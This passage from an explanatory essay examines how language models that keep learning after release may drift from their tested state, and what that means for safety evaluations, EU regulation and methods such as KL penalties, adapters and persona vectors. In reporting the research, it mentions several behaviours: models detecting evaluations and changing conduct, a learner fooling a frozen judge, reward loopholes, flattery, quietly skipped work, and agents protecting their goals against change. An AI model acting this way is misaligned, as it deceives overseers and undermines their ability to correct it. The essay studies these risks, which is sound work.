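|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17.5 | 37% |
| 1.7 years | 30 | 50% |
| 5 years | 87.6 | 74% |
| 170 years | about 2,970 | 99% |

Byrnes describes the new data approaching 100% of the total. If new data arrived at a constant pace, its share would keep rising towards 100%, but the last few per cent would take more than a lifetime. A system that generated its own data could go much faster.

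A token's influence on the model depends on its share of the data, but also on how strongly each update overwrites what came before. Suppose each update replaces a fixed fraction of what the model had learned earlier. After a year, 17% of the original learning remains if that fraction is 0.1%, and 84% remains if it is 0.01%, even though new tokens make up 37% of the data in both cases.

Evidence from fine-tuning is mixed. Chan reports that somebody turned the openly available GPT-OSS-20b back into a "base" model, without the manner of an assistant, by training it on a small collection of web text. A little new data can evidently undo much of a model's post-training. But Chan also cites Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuned models learned shallow "wrappers" around existing circuits, which suggests that much of what they learned in pre-training remains. New skills also tend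 to rely on old ones. For example, a model that had spent five years learning chemistry would still read its instructions in a language it learned in pre-training.

This matters for Byrnes's conclusion because the decent behaviour he expects to disappear comes partly from post-training, whose effects seem easier to remove than those of pre-training. His argument would not require the effects of pre-training to fade completely, since the model could stop behaving decently and still know English and chemistry.

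### Can a model's character keep up?

One commenter in the discussion of the sealed box was more hopeful, and suggested that developers could continue character training, in which a model practises behaving according to a description of its intended character, for as long as the model learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a scenario in which developers do a small amount of this training every day before returning the updated model to users. If it made up 5% of every update, its share of all the model's training data would rise towards 5% over the years, while the share from pre-training would fall towards zero. Byrnes's picture of an objective that eventually supplies everything would then be wrong.

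The commenter also argued that existing values affect what an agent learns from experience. People interpret events according to what they already care about, which often strengthens those values. They set subgoals that fit their values, get better at reaching them, and tend to notice when reaching a subgoal no longer serves its original purpose. A model could likewise check its new behaviour against its character before learning from it. The commenter thought it more than 50% likely that good character would survive, but was less sure about superintelligent systems.

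Byrnes doubts that the extra training would keep working. Training a model to be honest by describing honesty relies on what "honest" means in the text it learned from. If everybody on the internet who promised to be honest had then told a lie, the same training would produce a liar. The further a model drifts from its pre-trained state, the less reason to expect the description to have the intended effect. A developer could use a separate, frozen model to judge good character, but Byrnes expects a strong learner to find ways of fooling it. Training against the judge that is weak enough to avoid this might be too weak to correct a model that had drifted far.

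The objection about meaning seems too strong for a model that works with people every day, because the model keeps encountering "honest" in ordinary use and its users would soon notice if it misunderstood the word. That objection fits the sealed box better, where the models talk only to one another. The objection about the frozen judge also applies outside the box, since Composer found loopholes in a reward that its developer was watching closely.

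The commenter's comparison with people is also incomplete. Byrnes attributes human decency to social instincts that evolution built into the brain and that experience doesn't easily remove. In a language model, the character and the new lessons are stored in the same weights. Chan asks whether developers could give networks a protected core, like the inner part of the philosopher W. V. Quine's "web of beliefs", where logic and fundamental values change much less readily than beliefs about everyday facts. She notes that networks may already learn in such layers to some extent, but it is an open question whether the inner layers would contain the right values.

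Nobody has tested either side's prediction over anything like the necessary time.

### Forces that narrow the outcome

Even a model with an immense reachable set may end up somewhere predictable, because many different paths can lead to similar results.

Objectives are the most obvious cause. Two coding assistants that earn rewards for working programs will both learn to find bugs, whatever else they learn. Bostrom argues more generally that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, are likely to help an intelligent agent whatever its final goals are. He calls this instrumental convergence. He also expects an agent to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if it continues to hold it. Such an agent would resist drift in its own values.

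Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win other agents' trust, because it prefers to have different goals, or because part of its goals takes more resources to store than it is worth. His claims apply to agents that reason well about long-term aims, and it isn't clear how far today's models fit that description. He also expects similar conduct without similar final goals. His other main thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so two agents might both protect themselves but want entirely different things. This convergence makes a model easier to predict but not necessarily safer.

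Similar data also narrows the range. Programmers everywhere use many of the same libraries, so models that learn from them will pick up the same functions and popular mistakes. There is also some evidence that models stay alike internally, since reinforcement learning changed their representations only a little in Shenfeld and colleagues' single training runs. *Utility Engineering* argues that models' political values are converging, though *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* asks how meaningful those results are. Such agreement could arise because many developers use similar training text and post-training methods, and it might weaken once models learned from different workplaces.

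Customers and developers also select among models. If an assistant becomes erratic, companies will stop paying for it and its developer will go back to an earlier checkpoint. This quickly removes many models whose strangeness bothers someone. It is much less effective against models that flatter users or quietly skip parts of their work, and may even favour them.

The market can also widen the range of minds by rewarding developers who relax their limits on updates. Byrnes thinks there is a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can found new sciences and industries by itself. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that open-source agents with unbounded updates will appear once continual learning is common. If these were clearly more capable than bounded agents, companies that had planned to bound their updates would have a commercial reason not to.

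### Would copies grow apart?

Most of these forces act on a model wherever it works, but different copies may have very different experiences. Chan offers two scenarios. In one, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. Together, these models would produce about 263 million sets of weights a year. In the other, half of the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

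The earlier drift model roughly shows what would happen if each copy had no anchor and a steady push of 0.1 up or down. "Sharing" means 100 copies average their positions after every update.

| After 10,000 updates | Typical distance from the tested model | Typical distance between two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies, all pushed the same way | 1,000 | 140 |
| Separate copies, pushed in opposite ways | 1,000 | 2,000 |
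| Sharing, all pushed the same way | 1,000 | 0 |
| Sharing, half pushed each way | 10 | 0 |

Copies that face the same pressure stay fairly close to each other while all moving far from the tested model, so an evaluator who compared them only with one another would see little wrong. Sharing updates removes the differences between copies and averages out most of the noise, but it doesn't reduce the drift they have in common. When workplaces push copies in opposite directions, sharing keeps the common model near its starting point, but that model doesn't suit either workplace especially well.

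Copies can also grow apart by chance, even with identical jobs. Suppose an assistant answers either formally or casually, and users are equally happy with both. It begins with one past success in each style, chooses a style in proportion to its past successes, and counts every answer as another success. This process is called a Pólya urn. The share of formal answers is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, and two copies end up 33 percentage points apart on average. If users rewarded formal answers even slightly more often, both copies would eventually answer formally almost always.

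Feedback therefore makes copies alike in what users reward but lets them differ in what users don't notice or care about, some of which may matter a great deal to an evaluator. For example, few office workers would ever learn how their assistant responds to a request for help with a weapon, so their feedback would do little to keep that response the same across copies.

The choice between separate and shared learning will probably depend on cost and confidentiality. Baseten (2026), a company that sells AI infrastructure and so has an interest in the matter, argues that continual learning is inseparable from specialisation, because a model needs more resources to remember a wider range of things. Rival law firms would also have good reason to refuse to let one model learn from both their files. But a shared model gets far more experience, which seemed to help in the OpenClaw-RL experiments.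 An obvious compromise is a common base model with a separate adapter for each customer. Updates to the base would change the model for every customer at once, while the adapters would diverge from one another.

No published experiment seems to have measured how far copies of one model diverge after months in different workplaces. If agents could eventually exchange memories and skills at will, it might become hard to say what counts as a copy. Bostrom suggests that such a population could resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate individuals, and that it might make more sense to tell its members apart by their final goals than by their memories or abilities.

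## What is a safety evaluation worth once the model changes?

A safety evaluation describes the version of a model that evaluators tested, so it is evidence about the model people use only while the two behave alike. Developers could repeat the tests after every update, but this takes time, random error hides small declines in safety, and the model may learn from the tests.

### From the tested checkpoint to the model in use

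Suppose evaluators send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses 980 of them. They conclude that it will refuse about 98% of such requests from users. This assumes that the test requests resemble the ones users will send, and that the model they use will behave like the tested one. Freezing the weights largely secures the second assumption. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that government safety institutes rely on this assumption when they report on a model before release. If the model keeps learning after release, someone has to show separately that the report still applies.

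Fazl Barez, who wrote the Initiative's essay, says that such an evaluation has a "half-life", though some findings would last much longer than others. A coding assistant that could write working Python at release will probably still do so after thousands of updates, because its users keep asking it for Python. A finding that a model can't exploit a certain vulnerability becomes false as soon as the model learns how. Refusals can also weaken quickly, as Llama-2's did during about 120 updates on harmless data. Safety evaluators mostly want to know what a model can't or won't do, and those findings are the least durable.

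Training can also change behaviour that nobody thought to test. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, mentions a model that brought up goblins more often after its training rewarded a "nerdy" personality. The change was harmless, but few evaluators would have thought to check for it.

Software that monitors a deployed model can also go out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate their monitors on the released checkpoint. Some monitors check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of trouble. Once the model has learned to reason differently, such a monitor may flag harmless reasoning or miss new kinds of failure. A filter for toxic language should hold up better, because toxic language looks much the same whichever version of the model wrote it.

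*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the broader change as the loss of a "last-mover advantage". At present, safety training and testing come near the end of development, so no later training can undo their effects. A model that keeps learning goes on to train on users' data, which could undo them.

A model card, which Chan compares to a nutrition label, reports a developer's test results, so it too describes only the version the developer tested. If the model changes and then harms someone, investigators also have to work out whether the original training, the later learning or both caused the harm.

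### Testing every new version

Cursor already tests each new Composer checkpoint before release, which is practical when one model serves everybody and the tests run automatically. Testing every checkpoint is much harder when the tests need people. Experts check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon by giving it increasingly sophisticated requests, and they can't do that every five hours.

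Giving each user a separate model multiplies the testing required. If a million people each had a model that updated once a day, running a 1,000-item test after every update would require a billion answers a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every update ideal, but infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and differently to each user.

Short automatic tests are affordable, but random error limits what they can detect. If a model passes a share p of n independent items, the standard error of the measured pass rate, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

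√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.98 and n = 1,000, the standard error of the pass rate is 0.44 percentage points. A comparison of two versions includes the error of both runs, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.44 ≈ 0.63 points. A half-point drop in the true pass rate after an update is therefore smaller than the typical difference between two runs of an unchanged model.

The table below shows what happens if every update causes such a loss. The developer raises an alarm when the measured pass rate falls by more than it would in 95% of comparisons between two equally good versions.

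| After update | True pass rate | Chance of an alarm when compared with the previous version | Chance of an alarm when compared with the released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 15% | Over 90% |
| 10 | 93% | 12% | Nearly 100% |
| 40 | 78% | 9% | Nearly 100% |

At one update every five hours, the 40 losses add up to 20 points in just over eight days. Comparisons with the previous version would raise about four alarms in that time, while an unchanged model would cause about two. If the developer threw out the four updates that caused alarms, the model would still lose about 18 points. A comparison with the released checkpoint would probably reveal the decline within five updates.

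Real updates wouldn't be so regular, and many would do no damage. But the example shows why a developer who compares each version with the last, as Cursor does with Composer, can test honestly and still miss a large total change.

To catch a half-point loss in a single update four times out of five, the developer would need a larger test, with about 11,000 items for each version. Giving both versions the same items also reduces the error, because neither version gets an easier set by luck. But a model that keeps learning may become familiar with items it sees repeatedly.

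### Bio-creep in medical software

If each new drug is tested only against the one before it and found to be not much worse, then after several rounds the latest drug may be much worse than the first. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, investigated whether the same thing could happen to medical software that learns.

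In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms, and every later update needed its own review. That year the agency proposed an alternative. A manufacturer would describe in advance the changes it expected to make and how it would check them. Once the FDA had approved both, the manufacturer could release updates without another review. The proposal did not specify the checks, so Feng and colleagues simulated several possibilities.

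A new version was acceptable if it was better than the previous one on either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Every step was therefore acceptable, but each pair of steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

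In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the approved version at the end of 50 runs. Specificity was almost the same.

| Rule for approving a new version | Versions slowly get worse | Versions improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0.788 | 0.697 |
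| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

In the first simulation, comparing each version only with the previous one allowed bio-creep, and using a fixed baseline prevented most of it. The fixed baseline did worse in the second simulation because the original version was weak. A new version could lose much of what its predecessors had gained and still beat the original, so the fixed-baseline rule approved more than 40 updates, many of them harmful.

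The safest rule in these two simulations compares a new version with every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds to 0.2. To do this, it gives each proposal t a permitted chance of wrongful approval, αₜ, and keeps the sum of these chances within the limit:

Σ αₜ ≤ 0.2

If the developer divides the total evenly, each proposal gets about 1.3%. Tests this strict approve good updates more slowly. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.753 under this rule and 0.771 when each version only had to pass a comparison with the one before it.

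For a language model, these results suggest using more than one baseline. A model that refuses 98% of dangerous requests at release has little room to improve, so the released checkpoint is a good standard for refusals. For skills learned since release, the developer would need to compare the current model with its best version so far.

The simulations mostly assume that the patients stay the same. When Feng and colleagues let conditions change so that a worse version sometimes looked better, the strict rule failed, ending with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for keeping the first version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for rules that work when the data shifts. A fixed set of dangerous requests avoids part of this difficulty, since a request for malware should be refused whenever it is made, but the set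 may gradually become less like what people ask.

Feng and colleagues also found that their automatic rules could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts could carry out a thorough analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic procedure.

### When a model learns from its tests

Chan warns that the model may adapt to evaluations if a developer keeps repeating them. This could happen most directly if test conversations enter the training data along with users' conversations. A developer can prevent that by running the tests on a frozen copy of the model and keeping the results out of the training data.

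More subtly, choosing between versions by their scores tends to inflate the winner's score. If a developer tests 20 equally good candidates with a true pass rate of 98% and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be about 98.8% on average, because the winner was partly lucky. Testing it on new items would correct the estimate. If the developer keeps reusing the same items to choose later versions, it will tend to select versions that suit those particular items.

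A model may also behave differently in tests even if it has not seen the items before. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes preliminary research in which some systems, under certain circumstances, detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. The update describes the likelihood of such behaviour outside the laboratory as very uncertain. A model such as CodeBot could learn this behaviour after release.

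*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "silent monitoring" to reduce this risk. A monitor collects records of an agent's actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It does not question the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or write anything where the agent could read it. It sends its findings separately to a human evaluator, so they do not reach the agent directly. Some information will still get through if the developer changes the reward after reading the findings. That may be worth accepting, since Cursor made this kind of reward change to correct Composer's habit of asking needless questions.

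Chan suggests another method, metamorphic testing, which checks whether a relation between answers holds. For example, a model should give the same answer when an input is altered in a way that shouldn't matter. Her example is a self-driving car, which should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030. A chatbot should likewise refuse to write malware whether the user is polite or annoyed. Evaluators can keep making new pairs of inputs, which leaves the model less to memorise. However, a model that wrote malware for everybody would pass this test, and Chan doubts that methods like this will be enough.

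### Testing how a model learns

If nobody can test every version of a system that keeps learning, evaluators could instead study how the system tends to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose this as the main aim of evaluation for such systems. They call what a system can do and tends to do its behavioural profile, and the path of this profile over time its trajectory. Evaluators would estimate which profiles a system might reach and how likely each one is, then forecast the trajectory of a particular deployed copy.

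To do the first, they would build a sandbox, a controlled environment in which many copies go through long series of sessions. The evaluators could write the inputs, simulate users who react to the answers, or let the system choose its next task. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning, test each copy, and then let it continue learning. For instance, an evaluator could run 300 copies of CodeBot through six simulated months and measure their refusals after each simulated week.

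The same runs would provide training data for a predictive monitor, a second model that forecasts how the first will change. Each example would contain the system's state, the interactions that followed, and the behaviour that evaluators later measured. If the monitor's forecast showed that a deployed copy was likely to stop refusing certain requests, the developer could intervene before that happened.

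Even a large sandbox test leaves considerable uncertainty. If all 300 copies stayed safe, evaluators could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of copies would become unsafe under the same conditions. Among a million personal assistants, that could still mean almost 10,000 unsafe copies. The calculation also assumes that the simulated users behave like real ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two deeper obstacles. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially. If a difference doubles every ten updates, it becomes about a thousand times larger after 100. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would then extend a reliable forecast by only about 100 updates. Long-range weather forecasts fail for the same reason, even though meteorologists understand the equations well.

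The second obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that many different paths lead to. Every run in the sandbox might settle into a harmless pattern even though a rare series of inputs would lead to a harmful one. Testers can discover an unknown attractor in a single run, but they can't prove that there are no others, however many runs end harmlessly. An attacker could also search for inputs that lead to a harmful pattern.

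Nobody knows how serious these obstacles are for language models that learn. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and they recommend trying their proposal first on existing systems that store notes or learn within a session. Even if chaos makes it impossible to predict which copies will go wrong, evaluators might be able to predict what share will.

Barez also suggests using interpretability to inspect the model's internals. He compares ordinary evaluation to a driving test for a car that later modifies its own engine, and interpretability to checking whether the brakes are still connected. If researchers had found 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check those features after every update, perhaps detecting a problem before the model's behaviour visibly changed. Methods for following such features through training are not yet mature. The check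 could also miss a failure, because the features might survive while the model stopped recognising a request as harmful and so never activated them.

### European law on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for systems that learn after sale. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses the Act lists, apart from biometrics, the provider does this without an outside body.

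Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this as a change that may affect whether the system complies with the Act, or a change in its intended purpose. *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that point. The Commission's page shows Article 43 as it stood before a July 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it, so the current text may differ.

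Neither passage specifies how precisely a provider must describe future changes. "The ranking will adapt to recruiters' choices" would cover almost any change. A promise that accuracy for each group of applicants will stay within two points of the assessed system would be narrower, and somebody could check it. If a plan only required each version to be about as good as the last, every update could follow the plan while small losses added up, a problem known as bio-creep.

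*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), uses several cases to examine whether a change to an AI system is a substantial modification. The project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In one case, a retailer buys a system to rank outside applicants for junior jobs, then feeds it performance reviews so that it can also assess existing staff for promotion, and adds analysis of video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the past twelve months of applications, even though its accuracy may shift between demographic groups. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the answer depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the replacement.

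The first assessment is therefore the reference point for every later change, and a provider can choose how much that assessment covers. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

An update to one system can also make another system's evaluation out of date. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how sensitive its alarms are after surgery. The provider of the first system retrains it on more recent patients, in line with its approved update plan, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Each system has passed its own assessment, but neither update plan covers the combination.

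None of this binds providers yet. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July according to Cooley (2026), postponed them. Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

The exception also fits general-purpose assistants badly. They have separate obligations under the Act, but CERRE notes that they generally have no initial conformity assessment to measure later changes against. A company that builds a tool for filtering job applications on top of such an assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. If the assistant had already been learning from users for a year, that assessment would use the changed model as its baseline, so later comparisons would leave out any drift between the original release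 and the assessment.

Barez proposes that evaluation reports state how long their results should remain valid and which changes require a new evaluation. For example, a report on a coding assistant might expire after 50 updates, or as soon as the assistant's refusal rate falls two percentage points below the rate at release.

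## Can a learning model be kept close to its tested state?

Developers can slow a learning model's drift in several ways, a few of which also limit how far it can drift in total. Researchers have tried most of these methods on short sequences of tasks, but none over months of real use.

### Penalties for leaving an earlier policy

The most direct method makes it costly for the model to move. Chen and colleagues describe "continual alignment", in which a model keeps learning what people want from it, with a single loss:

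L = L_pref(θ) + λR(π_θ, π₍<ₜ₎) − γM₍<ₜ₎

L_pref measures how poorly the model satisfies the preferences it is learning now. R measures how far its policy π_θ (the probabilities it gives to possible answers) has moved from the earlier, aligned policies π₍<ₜ₎, and λ sets the penalty for that movement. M is an optional memory of past preferences, such as a store of old examples, and γ sets its influence.

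How far training can move the model depends heavily on which earlier policy R refers to. Suppose the released model complies with a dangerous request 2% of the time, and users' reactions reward complying one point more than refusing. If R is the KL divergence and λ = 1, training settles where the odds of complying are e^(1/λ) ≈ 2.7 times the odds under the reference policy.

| Rounds of training | Compliance if the reference is always the released model | Compliance if the reference is the previous version |
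|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 53% |
| 8 | 5% | 98% |

As in the earlier drift model, only an anchor that stays at the tested model caps the total change. Even then, the penalty directly restrains change only on the kinds of prompt the developer uses to calculate it.

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested a KL penalty in single training runs of up to 800,000 tokens. They trained models on harmless material, such as school mathematics, using six different losses, then gave them a questionnaire on the "Dark Triad" traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Models endorsed these traits more after long runs of ordinary fine-tuning, but the researchers found no statistically significant change with the KL penalty. The questionnaire comes closer to measuring values than a refusal rate does, although a model's answers may not match its conduct.

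The KL penalty did less to preserve refusals. Vennemeyer and colleagues tried five ways of coaxing Llama-3.1-8B into harmful answers, including role play and translation into Zulu. After mathematics training, these attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over all training lengths. On the other three subjects, the differences were within the margin of error. They report that the penalty slowed the rise in vulnerability in longer runs, but there is no clear benefit in these averages. The penalty also reduced the model's gains on its new tasks.

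### Choosing which examples to learn from

Another approach filters the training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* found that examples with large gradients eroded refusals the most, so its method avoids them. For each batch, it first drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average. From the remaining examples, it trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. The developer doesn't need a collection of safe examples.

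The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaged over the checkpoints from four successive datasets. O-LoRA trains a new adapter for each task, at right angles to the earlier ones, so that the tasks interfere less.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty, with the original model as reference | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
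| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium-gradient examples | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Selecting medium-gradient examples had the lowest compliance rate on every model, though its lead over O-LoRA on Qwen3 is small compared with the variation between stages. Average task scores were higher with selection than without it for Qwen2.5 (60.9 versus 59.1) and Qwen3 (58.1 versus 54.2), and nearly the same for Llama (46.4 versus 46.5). Choosing the smallest gradients instead lowered compliance further but reduced task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The main drawback of selection is that it increased computation by 51%.

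The filter slows the erosion but does not stop it, since Qwen2.5 complied with only about 2% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. It always keeps the examples nearest the median, even when most of the batch would do damage. It also measures gradients on the current model. As the model adopts a style of answer that once produced large gradients, that style will produce smaller ones, and more such examples will pass the filter.

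Refusal rates may also give little warning of a collapse. The paper builds on work by Peng and colleagues, who found that an aligned model's refusals survive small random changes to its weights but collapse abruptly beyond a certain distance, the edge of what they call the "safety basin". Evaluators can estimate how much room a model has left by changing its weights in many random directions and testing it each time. Qwen2.5 kept 83% of its original score on this measure after training on 3,000 medium-gradient examples, compared with 73% after a random selection. If each new dataset left 83% of the previous score, less than half of the original would remain after four.

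### Protecting earlier preferences

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, try to protect preferences directly. They trained models on six sets of preferences in turn, covering helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness among other things. Each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. A score r rises as training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the loss is

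L = −(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r)

where σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. The squared factor is the addition to a standard method. It is 0.78 for a pair the model still gets wrong, with r = −2, and 0.014 for a pair it has learned well, with r = 2. Training therefore concentrates on what the model hasn't learned. Li and colleagues also mix in stored examples from earlier tasks.

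After each task, one method edits the change in the weights before adding it to the model. It removes small components, which it treats as noise, and splits the rest into a part along the directions of earlier changes and a part at right angles to them. It halves the first part and keeps the second. For example, if earlier tasks had changed only the first of two weights, a new change of (4, 3) would become (2, 3).

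Qwen2.5-7B trained with LifeAlign had a final average score of 57.4, as graded by a second model. The average was 39.7 after training on the tasks in turn without protection against forgetting, 49.1 with ordinary replay, and 57.0 after training on all six tasks at once. During later training, scores on earlier tasks rose by an average of 1.3 points with LifeAlign and fell by 6.7 points with replay.

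This is good evidence that a model can learn several sets of preferences without losing the first, but the editing step doesn't cap the total change. If 100 updates each pushed the weights one unit in the same direction, the editing step would apply the first in full and halve the rest, so the weights would still move 50.5 units. The tests also measured only answer quality on the six datasets, and didn't include attempts to talk the model out of its refusals.

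### A frozen core with removable parts

Developers can also freeze the tested network and put all new learning into adapters. Chen and colleagues suggest storing safety constraints in frozen layers and preferences about helpfulness in light adapters, but they present this as a promising direction and haven't tested it.

One comparison tested seven methods on sequences of ordinary language tasks, using an older model, T5-Large. When a single adapter learned all the tasks in sequence, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 40 points from its peak. With O-LoRA, which uses separate adapters, it fell by only 9. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, O-LoRA led to more forgetting than any other method, with a loss of 18 points as scored by the grading model. A method that limits forgetting in one kind of learning may therefore do badly in another.

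Freezing a model's core weights doesn't keep its behaviour close to that of the tested model. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) took three models of about a billion parameters and trained a single adapter for each on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples per task. They measured the KL divergence between each model's next-token probabilities with the adapter on and off. After the third task, the divergence was 3.3 for Qwen, 3.8 for Llama and 8.0 for Gemma. A divergence of 8.0 means that the tokens Gemma now favoured were typically about 3,000 times as likely as before. Part of this shift may only be a change of format, because the training answers were single letters or numbers.

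A developer can switch off an adapter and get back exactly the model that was tested. If a single adapter accumulates all the updates, switching it off discards everything the model has learned since deployment. Separate adapters let the developer delete only some of it, but the system then has to choose the right adapter for each request, and somebody has to work out which one caused a fault.

### Repeating the character training

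Character training could limit drift if developers repeated it while the model learned its job, as in the daily scenario described in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* Suppose ordinary learning moved the model 10 units further from its starting point between sessions, and each session halved the total distance. The model would eventually be about 20 units away before each session and 10 units away after it. The drift would stay bounded only if every session trained the model towards the same character. If the current model wrote or graded its own practice examples, that target character could drift too.

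Nobody seems to have published a test that alternates character training with months of work. In the closest experiment, Vennemeyer and colleagues used another loss, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains the model on its task and on pairs of safe and unsafe answers at the same time. ORPO produced no significant change on the Dark Triad questionnaire. After mathematics training with ORPO, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the six methods, but ORPO had no clear advantage on the other subjects.

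That protection greatly reduced how much the model learned. After 800,000 tokens of training, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while a model trained by inoculation prompting solved 73.5%. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some of the training prompts, so that the model links such behaviour to being asked for it. Attacks succeeded about equally often against the ORPO model (8.7%) and the inoculation-prompted model (9.3%), but the latter did drift on the questionnaire.

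### Keeping lessons as readable text

If a model stores what it learns only as text notes, its weights stay fixed. But in Harrington and colleagues' experiments, notes worked less well than weight updates for accumulating unrelated skills.

An agent's character can also change while it works, even though its weights stay fixed. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured this in long coding sessions with 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. The changes were mostly in a model's tone and how it presented itself, which are weak evidence about its values. Coding tools often replace a long history with a summary to save space, but this did not reliably restore the model's usual character.

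A developer can remove such drift by starting a new session with no history. Drift from saved notes, like that of the coding agent that refused less after writing down its own strategies, would return once the notes were loaded again. Storing what a model learns as text therefore doesn't firmly limit how much its behaviour can change, but it makes changes much easier to find and undo.

### Watching for changes in character

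Somebody has to notice when any of these methods fails. Persona vectors, a technique from 2025, might reveal a change in a model's character before it becomes obvious in conversation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers record a network's average internal activity while it gives answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy (a habit of flattering or agreeing with the user), and while it gives answers that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages.

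Suppose two numbers describe the model's activity, and they average (3, 1) in sycophantic answers and (1, 1) in others. The vector is the difference, (2, 0). If the average for the model's ordinary answers later moves from (1, 1) to (1.6, 4), the model has moved 30% of the way towards sycophancy. The method misses the much larger change in the second number, because it detects only the traits that developers have thought to measure.

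It can also be hard to obtain a good vector. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that the first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy worked poorly, partly because Llama refused to produce enough examples of bad behaviour. Developers would have to check that a vector from the released model still represents the same trait after many updates. They could use the test in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which uses a vector from one checkpoint to push other checkpoints towards a trait and has another model score their replies.

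Developers can also use persona vectors during training. In "preventative steering", they add the vector for an unwanted trait to the network's activity while it trains, then remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the researchers who favoured this method for preserving the model's abilities had not tested whether the model still refused harmful requests.

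Steering a model away from a bad trait during training can backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which such steering raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from about 24% to about 51%. The model may have learned to compensate for the steering and continued to do so after it was removed. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model with only one training run per condition, so the result may not hold more widely.

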